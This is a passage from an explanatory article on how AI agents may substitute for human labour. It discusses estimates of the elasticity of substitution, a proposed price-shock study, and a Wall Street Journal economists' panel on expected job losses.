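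But small changes in the assumptions reverse this conclusion. If the price fell only fivefold, the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' range, σ would be 3.3. If better models and new customers would have increased use tenfold even at the old price, the price drop would explain only the remaining 20-fold rise, and σ would be 1.2. Tokens are also a poor measure of work, because a model can use more of them without finishing more tasks. The average coding request on OpenRouter used about 61,000 tokens, while ordinary requests used about 9,500.

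A convincing estimate would need a change in the price of agents that was unrelated to the demand for labour. For example, a chip shortage might lead one AI provider to raise its prices, which would affect firms that had built their systems around its models but not similar firms that used a rival's. Researchers could then compare how many people the two groups employed. They would also have to count finished tasks, measure the time people spent checking them, and follow applicants whom the firms did not hire.

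Even this would give σ for only one set of tasks and one generation of agents. A bookkeeping agent that needs constant help may be a poor substitute for a bookkeeper, but its next release may be a nearly perfect one.

### What economists expect

Economists disagree about jobs more than about productivity. In *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, Chandar describes a Wall Street Journal panel of 16 economists, all of whom expected AI to raise productivity. Five expected it to lead to a net loss of jobs, eight expected no change and two expected growth. The five were Chandar himself, Daron Acemoglu, Rebecca Henderson, Pascual Restrepo and Justin Wolfers. They also said that AI was more likely to replace workers than to complement them, and that it would reduce demand for office jobs.

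The panel is small, and its members may have interpreted the Journal's question about jobs differently. The question gave no clear time horizon, and Chandar was thinking of roughly the next 50 years. He suspects that those who answered "no change" meant a very small or very uncertain change. Economists can also expect job losses without believing that AI will transform the economy. In a 2025 paper, Acemoglu predicted that AI would add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade.

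Chandar, who co-wrote the study of young workers, does not expect AI to leave most people unable to find a job. He thinks fewer people will choose to work, even if wages rise, because AI will make goods cheaper and more people will receive income from capital or the government. His "net job loss" is therefore largely a fall in labour supply, which on its own would tend to raise wages, whereas the weaker hiring of young Americans looks more like a fall in labour demand.
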